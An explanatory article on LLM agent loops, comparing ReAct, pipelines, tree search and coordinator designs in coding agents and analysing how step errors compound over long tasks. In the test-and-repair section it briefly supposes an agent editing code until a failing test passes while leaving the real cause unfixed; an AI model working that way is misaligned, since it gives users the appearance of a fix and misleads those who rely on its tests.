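# Execution loops in LLM agents: the common patterns, how failures spread through them, and where oversight can act

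## What an agent loop is

An agent loop is the cycle by which a language model works through a task that takes more than one action. The model outputs a request, such as to run a command or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the software reaches a limit that a developer set. Coding assistants and personal assistants connected to people's email and calendars work this way.

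*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) traces the agent loop to the sense-think-act loop of classical artificial intelligence, in which a program perceives its surroundings, picks an action and perceives again. Some early systems picked actions using fixed rules, while others used planners that searched an explicit model of the world. An LLM agent uses a language model for this step.

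### Why one model call is not enough

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next, so each call's input has to include everything that should influence the answer. One call is usually enough to draft a letter or explain a regulation. Alenezi notes that the first products that used language models mostly worked this way, taking one prompt and returning one answer.

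Other tasks depend on facts that the model has not seen or that do not exist yet. For example, the reason a test fails depends on the contents of particular files and the output of a particular program. In a single call, the model could guess the cause, and for a common bug it might be right. But checking the guess requires a result from outside the model, and what to check next depends on that result. An O'Reilly tutorial on building agents gives the usual sequence for programming work: read a file, edit it, run it, see the error, fix it. Nobody can write the fix in advance, because it depends on the error.

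The loop supplies the missing results one at a time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes each such request in its developer documentation as a round trip between the model and the developer's application, which does the actual executing. (Anthropic also runs some tools on its own servers. There the application usually just reads the final answer, and the round trips happen out of the developer's sight.)

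Developers use the terms "agent", "harness" and "framework" loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes them. An *agent* is a model plus a *harness*, and the harness is everything except the model: the loop, the tools, the permissions, the stop conditions and the code that assembles what the model reads. A *framework* is a library that developers import to build an agent, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a finished harness, while someone who imports LangGraph still has to build one. According to the study, the distinction was clear in 2025 but is becoming less clear in 2026, as framework vendors ship harnesses and harnesses become libraries.

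A *tool call* is a structured request by the model that the harness executes. The harness then adds the result, called the *observation*, to what the model reads next. A *step* is one turn of the loop and consists of a model call, the action it requests and the observation. The *context* is all the text the model receives in one call, including earlier steps. The *trajectory* is the full record of the steps in one run.

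### The ReAct paper

Most current agents descend from a pattern introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". At the time, one line of research had models write out their reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, and another had them issue actions in simulated environments. *ReAct* combined the two in a cycle in which the model writes a thought, then an action, and then receives an observation.

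Their formal description is short. At time *t* the agent has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the sequence of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and it picks its next action on the basis of that context. Yao and colleagues then enlarged the set of possible actions to include free text. A thought is an action of this textual kind. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. Its whole effect is on the context, which becomes *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), so that a thought works as a note for the next call.

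ReAct tested the idea on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the day, by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For comparison, it also used versions of the examples without the thoughts, so that the model only acted, and versions without the actions and observations, so that it only reasoned. Two of the four benchmarks were about knowledge. HotpotQA has questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. The other two required longer sequences of actions, in a text game about household chores (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

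| Benchmark and measure | ReAct | Actions only | Reasoning only | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER, accuracy (%) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed (%), best prompt set | 71 | 45 | not tested | 37 |
| WebShop, tasks completed (%) | 40.0 | 30.1 | not tested | 29.1 |

ReAct beat acting without reasoning on every benchmark, by about two points on the knowledge tasks and ten or more on the interactive ones. On HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. The best prompting results on both knowledge benchmarks came from hybrids that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many chain-of-thought answers.

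Yao and colleagues also classified the causes of 50 failed HotpotQA runs for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. These included a pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. The samples are small and the model is long outdated, so the percentages are only of historical interest. But access to outside results still removes some mistakes and introduces others.

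### From parsed text to tool calls

The actions in ReAct were plain text. For the Wikipedia tasks, the model could write `search[...]`, `lookup[...]` or `finish[...]`, and the surrounding software had to find that string in the output and act on it. A missing bracket or slightly different phrasing could prevent the software from recognizing the action. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this early practice of explaining tools in prose inside the prompt as too fragile for production use.

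Model providers then trained their models to use the format. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to recognise when a developer's function was needed and to output its arguments as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Other providers have their own versions. In Claude's case, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input that follows a schema. The application uses the identifier to match the result to the request. A separate field gives the reason the model stopped, and the harness keeps looping as long as that reason is a tool call.

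The cycle stayed the same. The model's requests became more reliable, but only in form, since a request can fit its schema and still name the wrong file. The model still cannot execute anything itself. Alenezi emphasizes this because the software between a request and its execution can also check, restrict or refuse the request.

### The loop in nine lines

Parsing has not died out, and one of the most widely used research agents shows how little a working loop needs. Mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from public software projects. Its project page, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, gives the size of the agent class as some 100 lines of Python, with a little more for the parts that call the model and run commands. The only tool is bash, the ordinary command line. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, read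 through the code and found that it extracted its commands from the model's text and did not depend on function calling. Stripped of everything optional, the loop looks like this:

```
context = [instructions, task]
while True:
    output = call_model(context)
    context.append(output)
    action = extract_action(output)
    if action == "finish":
        break
    observation = execute(action)
    context.append(observation)
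```

The first `append` line adds the model's output to the context, and the second adds whatever the command returned. The next call to the model receives the whole context.

*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues on the same design, adds a refinement that matters in practice. When a command times out, or the model's output contains no recognisable command, the harness appends the error message to the context and calls the model again instead of crashing, so that the model can try something else.

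The project reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with this small loop. Barbaste and colleagues place such results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, but caution that the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Most of the extra code in the large systems handles safety, error recovery and cost control. For example, Alenezi's generic version of the loop checks each proposed action against a policy before executing it, caps the number of steps, and switches to a fallback when it reaches the cap.

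### A run in four steps

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a test named `test_invoice_total` fails, and the agent's harness keeps only the first 20 lines of any command's output.

| Model call | What the context contains | What the model requests | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and task | Run the test | The test expected 108.00 and got 100.00 |
| 2 | The same, plus the first request and the test result | Show the file `invoice.py` | The code adds tax at a rate that it reads from the project's settings |
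| 3 | The same, plus the second request and the code | Search the project for `tax_rate` | Twenty matching lines, one of which sets the rate to 8% |
| 4 | The same, plus the third request and the search result | Finish, and report that the program computes the total before it loads the tax rate | None, because the run is over |

The report is wrong. The search found 23 matches, and the last one, in a settings file that applies only during tests, set the tax rate to zero. That line was missing from the context at call 4, which contained a rate of 8%, code that applied the rate, and a total with no tax in it. A timing problem was a reasonable inference from those three facts.

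Every output in this run became part of a later input. The test result at step 1 pointed to a missing 8%, which is why the model asked to see the invoice code, and the code is why it searched for `tax_rate`. The cut-off search result entered the context in the same way as the accurate test result had, and nothing in the text set the two apart. In mini-SWE-agent the dependence is complete. Its project page describes the history as linear, with each step appended to the messages, so the trajectory and the text that goes to the model are the same thing. (Many other harnesses shorten or summarise old context, since it otherwise grows with every step.)

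The same property allows a run to recover. Zhu and colleagues point out that an observation that contradicts the model's expectation can enter the next thought and redirect the work without outside help. At step 4, one more command to print the tax rate during the test would have returned zero and exposed the mistake.

Changes to files also last from step to step, as the context does. This agent only read files, but if an agent edits them, the changes stay on disk whether or not the context still mentions them. Mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a fresh shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next step, but edits to files do.

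### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on reliable computing distinguish faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the cause of an error. In this example, it is the harness's rule of keeping 20 lines and dropping the rest without a warning. An *error* is the wrong state that a fault produces, here a context in which an incomplete list of settings appears complete. A *failure* is a result that breaks the task's requirements, here the report's incorrect diagnosis.

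A fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. The 20-line rule did no harm in the first two steps because neither output was that long. The error would not have caused a failure if the model had printed the rate before answering. The fault was in the harness before the run began, the error entered at step 3, and the failure appeared at step 4, in text that the model wrote. A developer who reads only the final report would probably blame the model's reasoning, rewrite the instructions, and leave the 20-line rule in place for the next run.

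## Which loops popular frameworks and products use

In two 2026 studies of agent source code, one of 13 agents and one of 11, most of the coding agents used a ReAct loop as their main structure. The studies define the loop somewhat differently. Both are almost entirely about coding, so they don't show how common the loop is in agents that do other work.

### Two counts from source code

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the code of 13 open-source coding agents at fixed versions. It traces each agent's main loop from its entry point and cites the file and line behind each claim. Seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main structure: OpenCode, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, OpenHands, Cline, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Of the other six, Agentless runs a fixed pipeline, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus work in phases, DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools search a tree of possible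 actions, and Aider waits for its user to start each round of edits.

Those labels describe only each agent's outermost structure. Rombaut identifies five building blocks (ReAct, generate-test-repair, plan-execute, multi-attempt retry and tree search) and finds that 11 of the 13 agents combine several of them. Agentless and mini-swe-agent come closest to using just one. Some agents outside the group of seven also use ReAct inside a larger structure, as Prometheus does within the stages of its graph. More than seven of the agents therefore use ReAct, and most of those have added something to it.

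The second study, by Barbaste and colleagues, covers eleven production harnesses and finds variations of ReAct in all of them. Nine use a plain iterative loop: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, mini-swe-agent, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps, uses an event-driven version. Aider's loop is built around reflection, which sends the results of checks back to the model for another try. Some of the eleven also have a coordinator that hands work to other agents. Barbaste and colleagues treat this coordination as a layer on top of the iterative loop.

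Aider only loosely counts as a ReAct agent. Its model has no tools to call and cannot search the project or open a file by itself, and Rombaut puts it in a separate class for roughly that reason. If a ReAct loop means the model decides each next step from the latest result, ten of eleven is the safer count.

The two samples share six systems, so adding their totals would count those six twice. Merging the lists gives 18 different systems, 11 of which run a plain sequential ReAct loop as their main structure.

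### How far the counts reach

Neither sample is random. Rombaut started with 22 candidates, removed near-duplicates and aimed to cover the range of designs, which favours unusual designs. An agent with a few dozen followers counts as much as one with a hundred thousand.

Weighting by popularity makes ReAct look more dominant. Rombaut lists each project's GitHub stars as a rough proxy for adoption. The seven ReAct agents include the five most-starred projects and have about 90% of all stars in the sample. But starring a project takes only one click. Barbaste and colleagues report that Claw Code, a community reimplementation of Claude Code, collected about 100,000 stars within days of its release, a count that reflects publicity more than daily use.

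Access to source code limits both studies too. Rombaut left out Claude Code, Cursor and other products without readable source. Barbaste and colleagues include Claude Code, but they worked from an unofficial source snapshot that circulated in March 2026, and they warn that the product shipping in July may differ. Their reading of Gemini CLI may also soon be out of date, because Google has announced a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI.

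Reading code shows what a system can do, which is not always what it does in practice. For example, OpenHands can execute several tool calls in parallel, but its default limit is one at a time. Rombaut worked alone, used language models to help navigate the code, and later checked 296 claims against the repositories. He corrected 19, mostly line numbers, so misreadings are probably a smaller problem for the counts than the choice of agents.

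The largest gap concerns agents that developers build with general frameworks, such as LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework or Google's ADK. The only one that either study identifies in its sample is Prometheus, a coding agent built on LangGraph, so the figures cannot show which loop is most common in, say, customer-service agents. (Rombaut excluded CrewAI because it is mainly about coordinating several agents.)

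Agents built on the same framework can use different loops. Prometheus uses LangGraph to define stages and the permitted moves between them, with a ReAct loop inside individual stages. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, has used it to build Deep Agents, a general harness with a to-do planner and subagents. Anyone assessing an agent built on LangGraph therefore has to look at the graph its developer wrote.

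### Who chooses the next step

For tracing errors, the useful differences between loops are who chooses the next step and where a result can change the plan.

| Loop | Who chooses the next step | Where a result can change the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model | After each action or batch of actions | Codex CLI |
| Fixed pipeline | The developer, in advance | Nowhere, though each result feeds the next stage | Agentless |
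| Plan-then-execute | The model, when it writes the plan | Only at points set aside for replanning | Plan modes, which combine it with ReAct |
| Generate-test-repair | The harness runs the checks, and the model writes the repair | After a failed check | Aider |
| Reflection | The harness asks for a review, and the model acts on it | After the review | Goal mode in OpenHands |
| Multi-attempt retry | The model within an attempt, the harness between attempts | Within an attempt, and when choosing among finished ones | SWE-agent's retry mode |
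| Tree search | The search procedure picks a branch, and the model proposes actions | At branch points, including earlier ones | Moatless Tools |
| Coordinator-worker | The coordinator assigns tasks, and each worker chooses its own steps | After each worker action, and when a worker reports back | Claude Code |

### ReAct in working code

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small agent called Ark for teaching and research. Its 18-line loop follows the same cycle as the minimal loop shown earlier, but stops with an error if it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

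Ark also ends runs differently. When the model asks to finish, it has to supply a patch, which is a list of exact changes to the code. A separate function in the harness checks the patch, and if that function returns nothing, the loop continues.

Production harnesses also let the model request several actions in one reply. Claude Code sorts these requests into batches. It runs read-only actions, such as searches, in parallel and edits and shell commands one at a time. It treats a tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless the tool's developer has marked it safe.

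Batching tool calls saves time, but the model can't use any of the results to change its plan until the whole batch has run. Suppose the agent investigating `test_invoice_total` requests an edit and a test run in the same reply. If the edit goes wrong, the model finds out only after the test has also run. Gemini CLI adds a setting to every tool that lets the model make one call wait for the previous one. This makes the calls run in order, but the model still chooses the second before seeing the result of the first.

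Users can also change the course of a run. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, queues messages that arrive while the agent is working and inserts them after the current round of tool calls. If a reply hits the length limit, Pi does not execute any of its tool calls, because a call in a cut-off reply can look valid but be incomplete.

### Fixed pipelines and phases

In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the order of steps before the run begins. Agentless has ten stages, each a separate script that passes its output to the next through files on disk. The early stages prompt the model to identify the files likely to contain the bug, then the likely classes or functions within those files, and then the likely lines. Later stages generate candidate patches, 20 by default, and choose one by majority vote. Each model call is a single prompt and response, with no earlier messages included.

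No stage can return to an earlier one. If the first stage picked `invoice.py` and overlooked the settings file that applies only during tests, every later stage would work without that file. Generating 20 patches would not help much, because all of them would start from the same incomplete selection. Voting can remove an odd mistake in one patch but cannot supply information missing from all of them.

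One version of Agentless takes this separation further. When it uses Anthropic's models, it gives the model an editing tool, but the harness answers every call with the same message that the edit succeeded. The call serves only to get the edit in a structured form, and the harness applies the edit later. The model therefore gets what looks like an observation but contains no information about the file.

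Fixed pipelines still have advantages. The model cannot depart from the set sequence of steps, a developer can inspect each stage separately, and an interrupted job can resume from the saved files. Barbaste and colleagues cite a result in which Agentless was competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. That result comes from older models, so it is weak evidence about which design works better now.

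Phased agents fall between a pipeline and a ReAct loop. AutoCodeRover first gives its model up to 15 rounds of searching with eight read-only tools. In a separate phase, the model then writes the patch from what it found, without tools. A search result can change the next search, but the model can't look for a missing file once the patch phase has begun.

Prometheus allows more movement between stages because its graph contains loops. The harness chooses the next stage based on recorded facts, such as whether an earlier stage reproduced the bug. Within each stage, the model chooses among that stage's tools. For example, the stage that verifies a fix can only run commands, while the editing stage has five file tools.

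### Plans before actions

A plan-then-execute agent writes out its steps first and then carries them out. In the strict form, the harness follows the list whatever the results turn out to be. Looser forms return to the planner after each step or after a failure. The invoice agent might plan to run the test, read the invoice code and correct the calculation. In the strict form it would go on to correct the calculation even if the test output had pointed to the settings. (The same rigidity has a security use, since hostile text in a result cannot add steps to a plan that is already fixed.)

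Plan-then-execute appears as an addition to ReAct, and neither study lists it as the main loop of any system. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe all have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and prepares a proposal before it changes any code. In Mistral Vibe's plan mode, the agent can write only to the plan file, and a review step controls the return to normal editing.

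After that review, the ordinary loop takes over, and the model can still depart from the plan after an unexpected result. A person who approves a plan in one of these products approves only what the model intends to do. The permissions that apply once editing resumes determine whether its later actions have to match the plan.

Planning and acting can also use different models. Cline, which runs inside the VS Code editor, lets users set a model for each mode, and the model switches modes with a tool call. Aider has an "architect" option in which one model describes the change and a second turns the description into edits.

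### Test, repair and reflect

Aider's automatic loop begins after the user has selected files and asked for a change. The model writes its edits as text, and the harness applies them, checks the code for errors, and runs any tests it has. If a check fails, the harness sends the error message and some of the surrounding code back to the model, which tries again, up to three times by default.

Rombaut calls this generate-test-repair, while Barbaste and colleagues call it reflection. Both terms describe a model reconsidering an attempt after receiving feedback, but the source of the feedback matters. A test is a separate program that can fail even when the model is confident. In the narrower sense of reflection, a language model reviews the work, and its comments inform the next attempt. A reviewing model can notice problems that no test covers, but it can also accept the same mistaken assumption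 that produced the error.

These checks can run when the model tries to stop rather than after every edit, as in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. If the model has changed code during the turn without producing fresh evidence that the code works, the harness rejects the final answer and tells the model to continue. In OpenHands's goal mode, a language model reads the record of a finished run and either ends the work or sends a follow-up prompt.

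In all these designs, feedback can only correct errors that the check covers. If Aider's user had not supplied the settings file, the failing invoice test would show that the repair had not worked, but the model could not open that file to find out why. It might change the invoice code until the test passed and leave the real cause unfixed.

### Several attempts

A retry loop starts the task again. SWE-agent's retry mode runs several complete attempts, each with its own ReAct loop, and a reviewer model picks the best result. The harness can give each attempt a different model or set of tools. Within an attempt, every observation can change the next action, but the attempts are independent, so a useful discovery in the first is not carried over to the second.

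Keeping the attempts independent helps here because a mistaken conclusion in one does not enter the context of the next. It protects less against a fault in something all the attempts use. In the invoice example, the rule that cuts search results to 20 lines would apply to every attempt. A different model might avoid the cut by searching for something narrower, but repeating the same search would lose the same lines.

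Tree search reuses parts of an attempt. Each node is a state the agent reached through a series of actions, and the branches are different ways to continue from it. DARS-Agent generates alternatives at selected points, mainly when it edits or creates a file or submits a patch. A language model acting as a critic then chooses among them locally, without assigning scores that later results could change.

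Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. One round has four parts:

1. The search procedure selects an existing node, weighing how well it has done so far against how little the search has explored it.
2. The model proposes an action from that node, which creates a new branch.
3. The harness carries out the action, and a value function gives the new state a reward between −100 and +100.
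4. The reward passes back up the tree and updates the nodes that led there.

A bad result far down one branch can therefore send the search back to a much earlier decision. At the end, a separate component compares the finished trajectories and chooses one. The search depends on accurate rewards. If the value function scores a wrong diagnosis highly, the search will explore that diagnosis more.

Going back also requires restoring the files to their earlier state. DARS-Agent resets its container, the isolated environment in which it works, and replays every action from the beginning up to the branch point. Longer branches take more work to replay. Moatless Tools keeps proposed file changes in memory and gives each node its own copy, so it can branch without replaying anything.

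The code for tree search can differ little from the code for an ordinary ReAct loop. In Moatless Tools, one component calls the model once and executes the actions the model returns. A plain loop can call that component repeatedly, or the tree search can call it from different nodes. Developers switch between the two through configuration.

### Coordinators and workers

In the coordinator-worker pattern, one agent divides a task and starts subagents to do the parts. Each subagent runs its own loop, usually ReAct, and returns a result. The coordinator reads the results and decides what to delegate next. Claude Code's coordinator mode organises the work into research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and limits the workers to 16 tools.

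A worker can change course after each of its own actions, but the coordinator sees only what the worker returns. In OpenCode, the subagent returns only its final text. In Mistral Vibe, the main agent does nothing else until the subagent finishes. If a worker investigated the invoice test and returned the wrong diagnosis, the coordinator would have to decide what to do without seeing the search result that misled the worker.

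How common the pattern is depends on the definition. Barbaste and colleagues find some form of delegation built into eight of their eleven systems. Only Claude Code, Codex CLI and Hermes have the narrower form with an explicit coordinating role, and Hermes requires a configuration change to use it. Pi leaves subagents to an optional extension, while Aider and mini-swe-agent have none. The study also finds that the systems delegate mostly to explore a codebase in parallel and less often to write code in parallel.

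### A shared pattern without a shared framework

Even if most agents run the same loop, the production harnesses in the second study do not get it from the same few libraries. Barbaste and colleagues searched the declared dependencies and source code of all eleven, roughly four million lines, for LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, Google's ADK and about ten other frameworks. None of the agent runtimes imported any of them. Even Gemini CLI used neither of Google's own frameworks.

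Aider and OpenCode come close to using an agent framework. Aider can install LlamaIndex, a library for searching documents, to answer questions about its own manual, but its main loop does not use it. OpenCode uses a software kit from Vercel to communicate with models and dispatch tool calls. The study classes that kit as a connection layer, not an agent framework. A stricter reader might count OpenCode as a partial exception because the kit handles part of the loop's work.

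The search could have missed privately modified copies of a framework or code that loads only at runtime. The researchers repeated it after three months and spent several weeks looking for counterexamples, so they probably would have found a widespread dependency. But the finding applies only to these eleven systems, not to coding agents in general. Prometheus, from the other sample, does run on LangGraph.

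Barbaste and colleagues suggest that product teams write their own loops because they need to see exactly what the model receives and debug failures. An agent that edits real code can do damage if a library silently changes a prompt. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's published warning to developers that frameworks can obscure prompts and responses. But it is an inference, because the researchers did not interview the teams.

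The loops are implemented differently. Codex CLI's is an asynchronous Rust program, Cline's calls itself for each round of tool use, and OpenCode's uses the saved message log as its list of pending work. Each team has written its own version of the ReAct cycle, so a bug in LangGraph would not reach these products through their agent runtimes, but a weakness in the ReAct pattern could still appear in all of them.

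Shared loop code is nevertheless becoming more common, as vendors package their harnesses for other developers to import. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK contains the tools, loop and context management of Claude Code. Databricks' Omnigent, which coordinates agents from several vendors, includes that SDK and the OpenAI Agents SDK among its standard dependencies. When Omnigent runs Claude through the Claude Agent SDK, it uses Anthropic's loop.

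## How small error rates add up over many steps

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail more often than not on a task of 70 steps, if one wrong step is enough to ruin the result. The calculation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that nothing repairs an error. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the length that an agent can complete with a chosen probability *s*:

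*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Steps the agent gets right | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.8% | 346 steps | 111 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

The 50% length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the errors can work for ten times as many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress can therefore look slow on single-step tests while the length of task a model can complete grows fast. But as the last column shows, a user who needs 99% reliability is still limited to ten steps, even when each step is 99.9% accurate.

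### What repair adds

If an agent corrects 80% of its errors before they do harm, a 1% error rate has the effect of a 0.2% rate. The number of steps at which the agent has a 50% chance of having made no uncorrected error then rises from 69 to about 346. This calculation treats a repaired error as if it had never happened, but a repair takes extra steps, and the mistake often stays in the context. The share of errors that agents repair also varies a lot. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports an average of 71.9% in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones.

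A harness can also build repair into every step by voting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step falls to about one in a million. A run of a million steps would still fail about two times in three, but with a lead of four votes it would succeed about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves, and their system made all of them without an error.

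The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The method requires someone to define the steps in advance, and an agent looking for a bug has no such list. At each step, the right answer also has to be more likely than any wrong one, and the votes have to be reasonably independent. To help keep them independent, the system discards answers whose form suggests that the model has made a mistake.

### Errors that make more errors likely

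Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required, and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

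The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models from 2025, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

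Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop was not simply due to earlier errors carrying forward into later totals.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that length had an effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own past mistakes.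 They suggest that it results from training, since a model that learns to predict likely text may continue the pattern of an error-filled history.

Model size helped with only one of these causes. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made much more difference. Qwen3 models in this mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. They also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and in the traces the researchers inspected, they did not refer back to old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering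 their accuracy.

When prompted to check their earlier work, Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B could see, the longer it lasted. But this task needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite effect across nine mostly older or small models, with success falling faster as tasks got longer if the history was shortened. Dropping old text can remove errors, but it can also remove information that the agent still needs (a later section covers compaction).

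### One wrong value can last a whole run

An error can also persist without making the model less accurate at later steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one at a time, without thinking mode. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and recognise whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately.

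In 20 runs, the model made no counter errors. Serval then raised the counter in one of the model's past answers to ten above the true value. In all 20 runs of this test, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later increase was correct, so a score like the one Sinha and colleagues used would show no loss of accuracy, even though every value after the change was wrong. An accurate reminder before each new record returned the counter to the correct value within two steps in every run.

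Irrelevant text also had a large effect on the counter. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but there was no detectable effect on copying or addition. In a shorter test of 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, but in none when the text came with a reminder of the correct count. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight stayed correct for at least five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

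The reminders came from the experimenter, who always knew the right count. A deployed agent would need its own reliable source for the count. Serval also tested only one family of small models on a single artificial task, and a counter that goes up by one is easier to maintain than a running total.

In the results for repeated codes, the model made about six times as many errors per step after step 200 as before it. At least part of this increase reflects harder steps rather than a decline on steps of the same difficulty. The model did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could appear only late in the run, and from new codes that it mistook for old ones.

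### Do agents have a half-life?

These experiments count steps, but the best-known data on long tasks measures their length by how long a human needs. The research organisation METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

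Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these curves arise because an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). This is the formula *p*ⁿ again, with human minutes in place of steps. The time horizon works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

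The constant rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across METR's models the ratio was roughly a fifth, so success fell off faster on short tasks than Ord's formula predicts. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant rate would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length.

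In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which allows the *hazard rate* (the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far) to rise or fall. The rate is constant when the curve's parameter *k* is 1, falls when *k* is less than 1, and rises when *k* is more than 1. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

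The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 1.7 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about six seconds. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

There is a more basic problem with concluding that risk falls during a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even when the risk within each task is constant, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because most of the hard tasks have already failed and those that remain are mostly easy.

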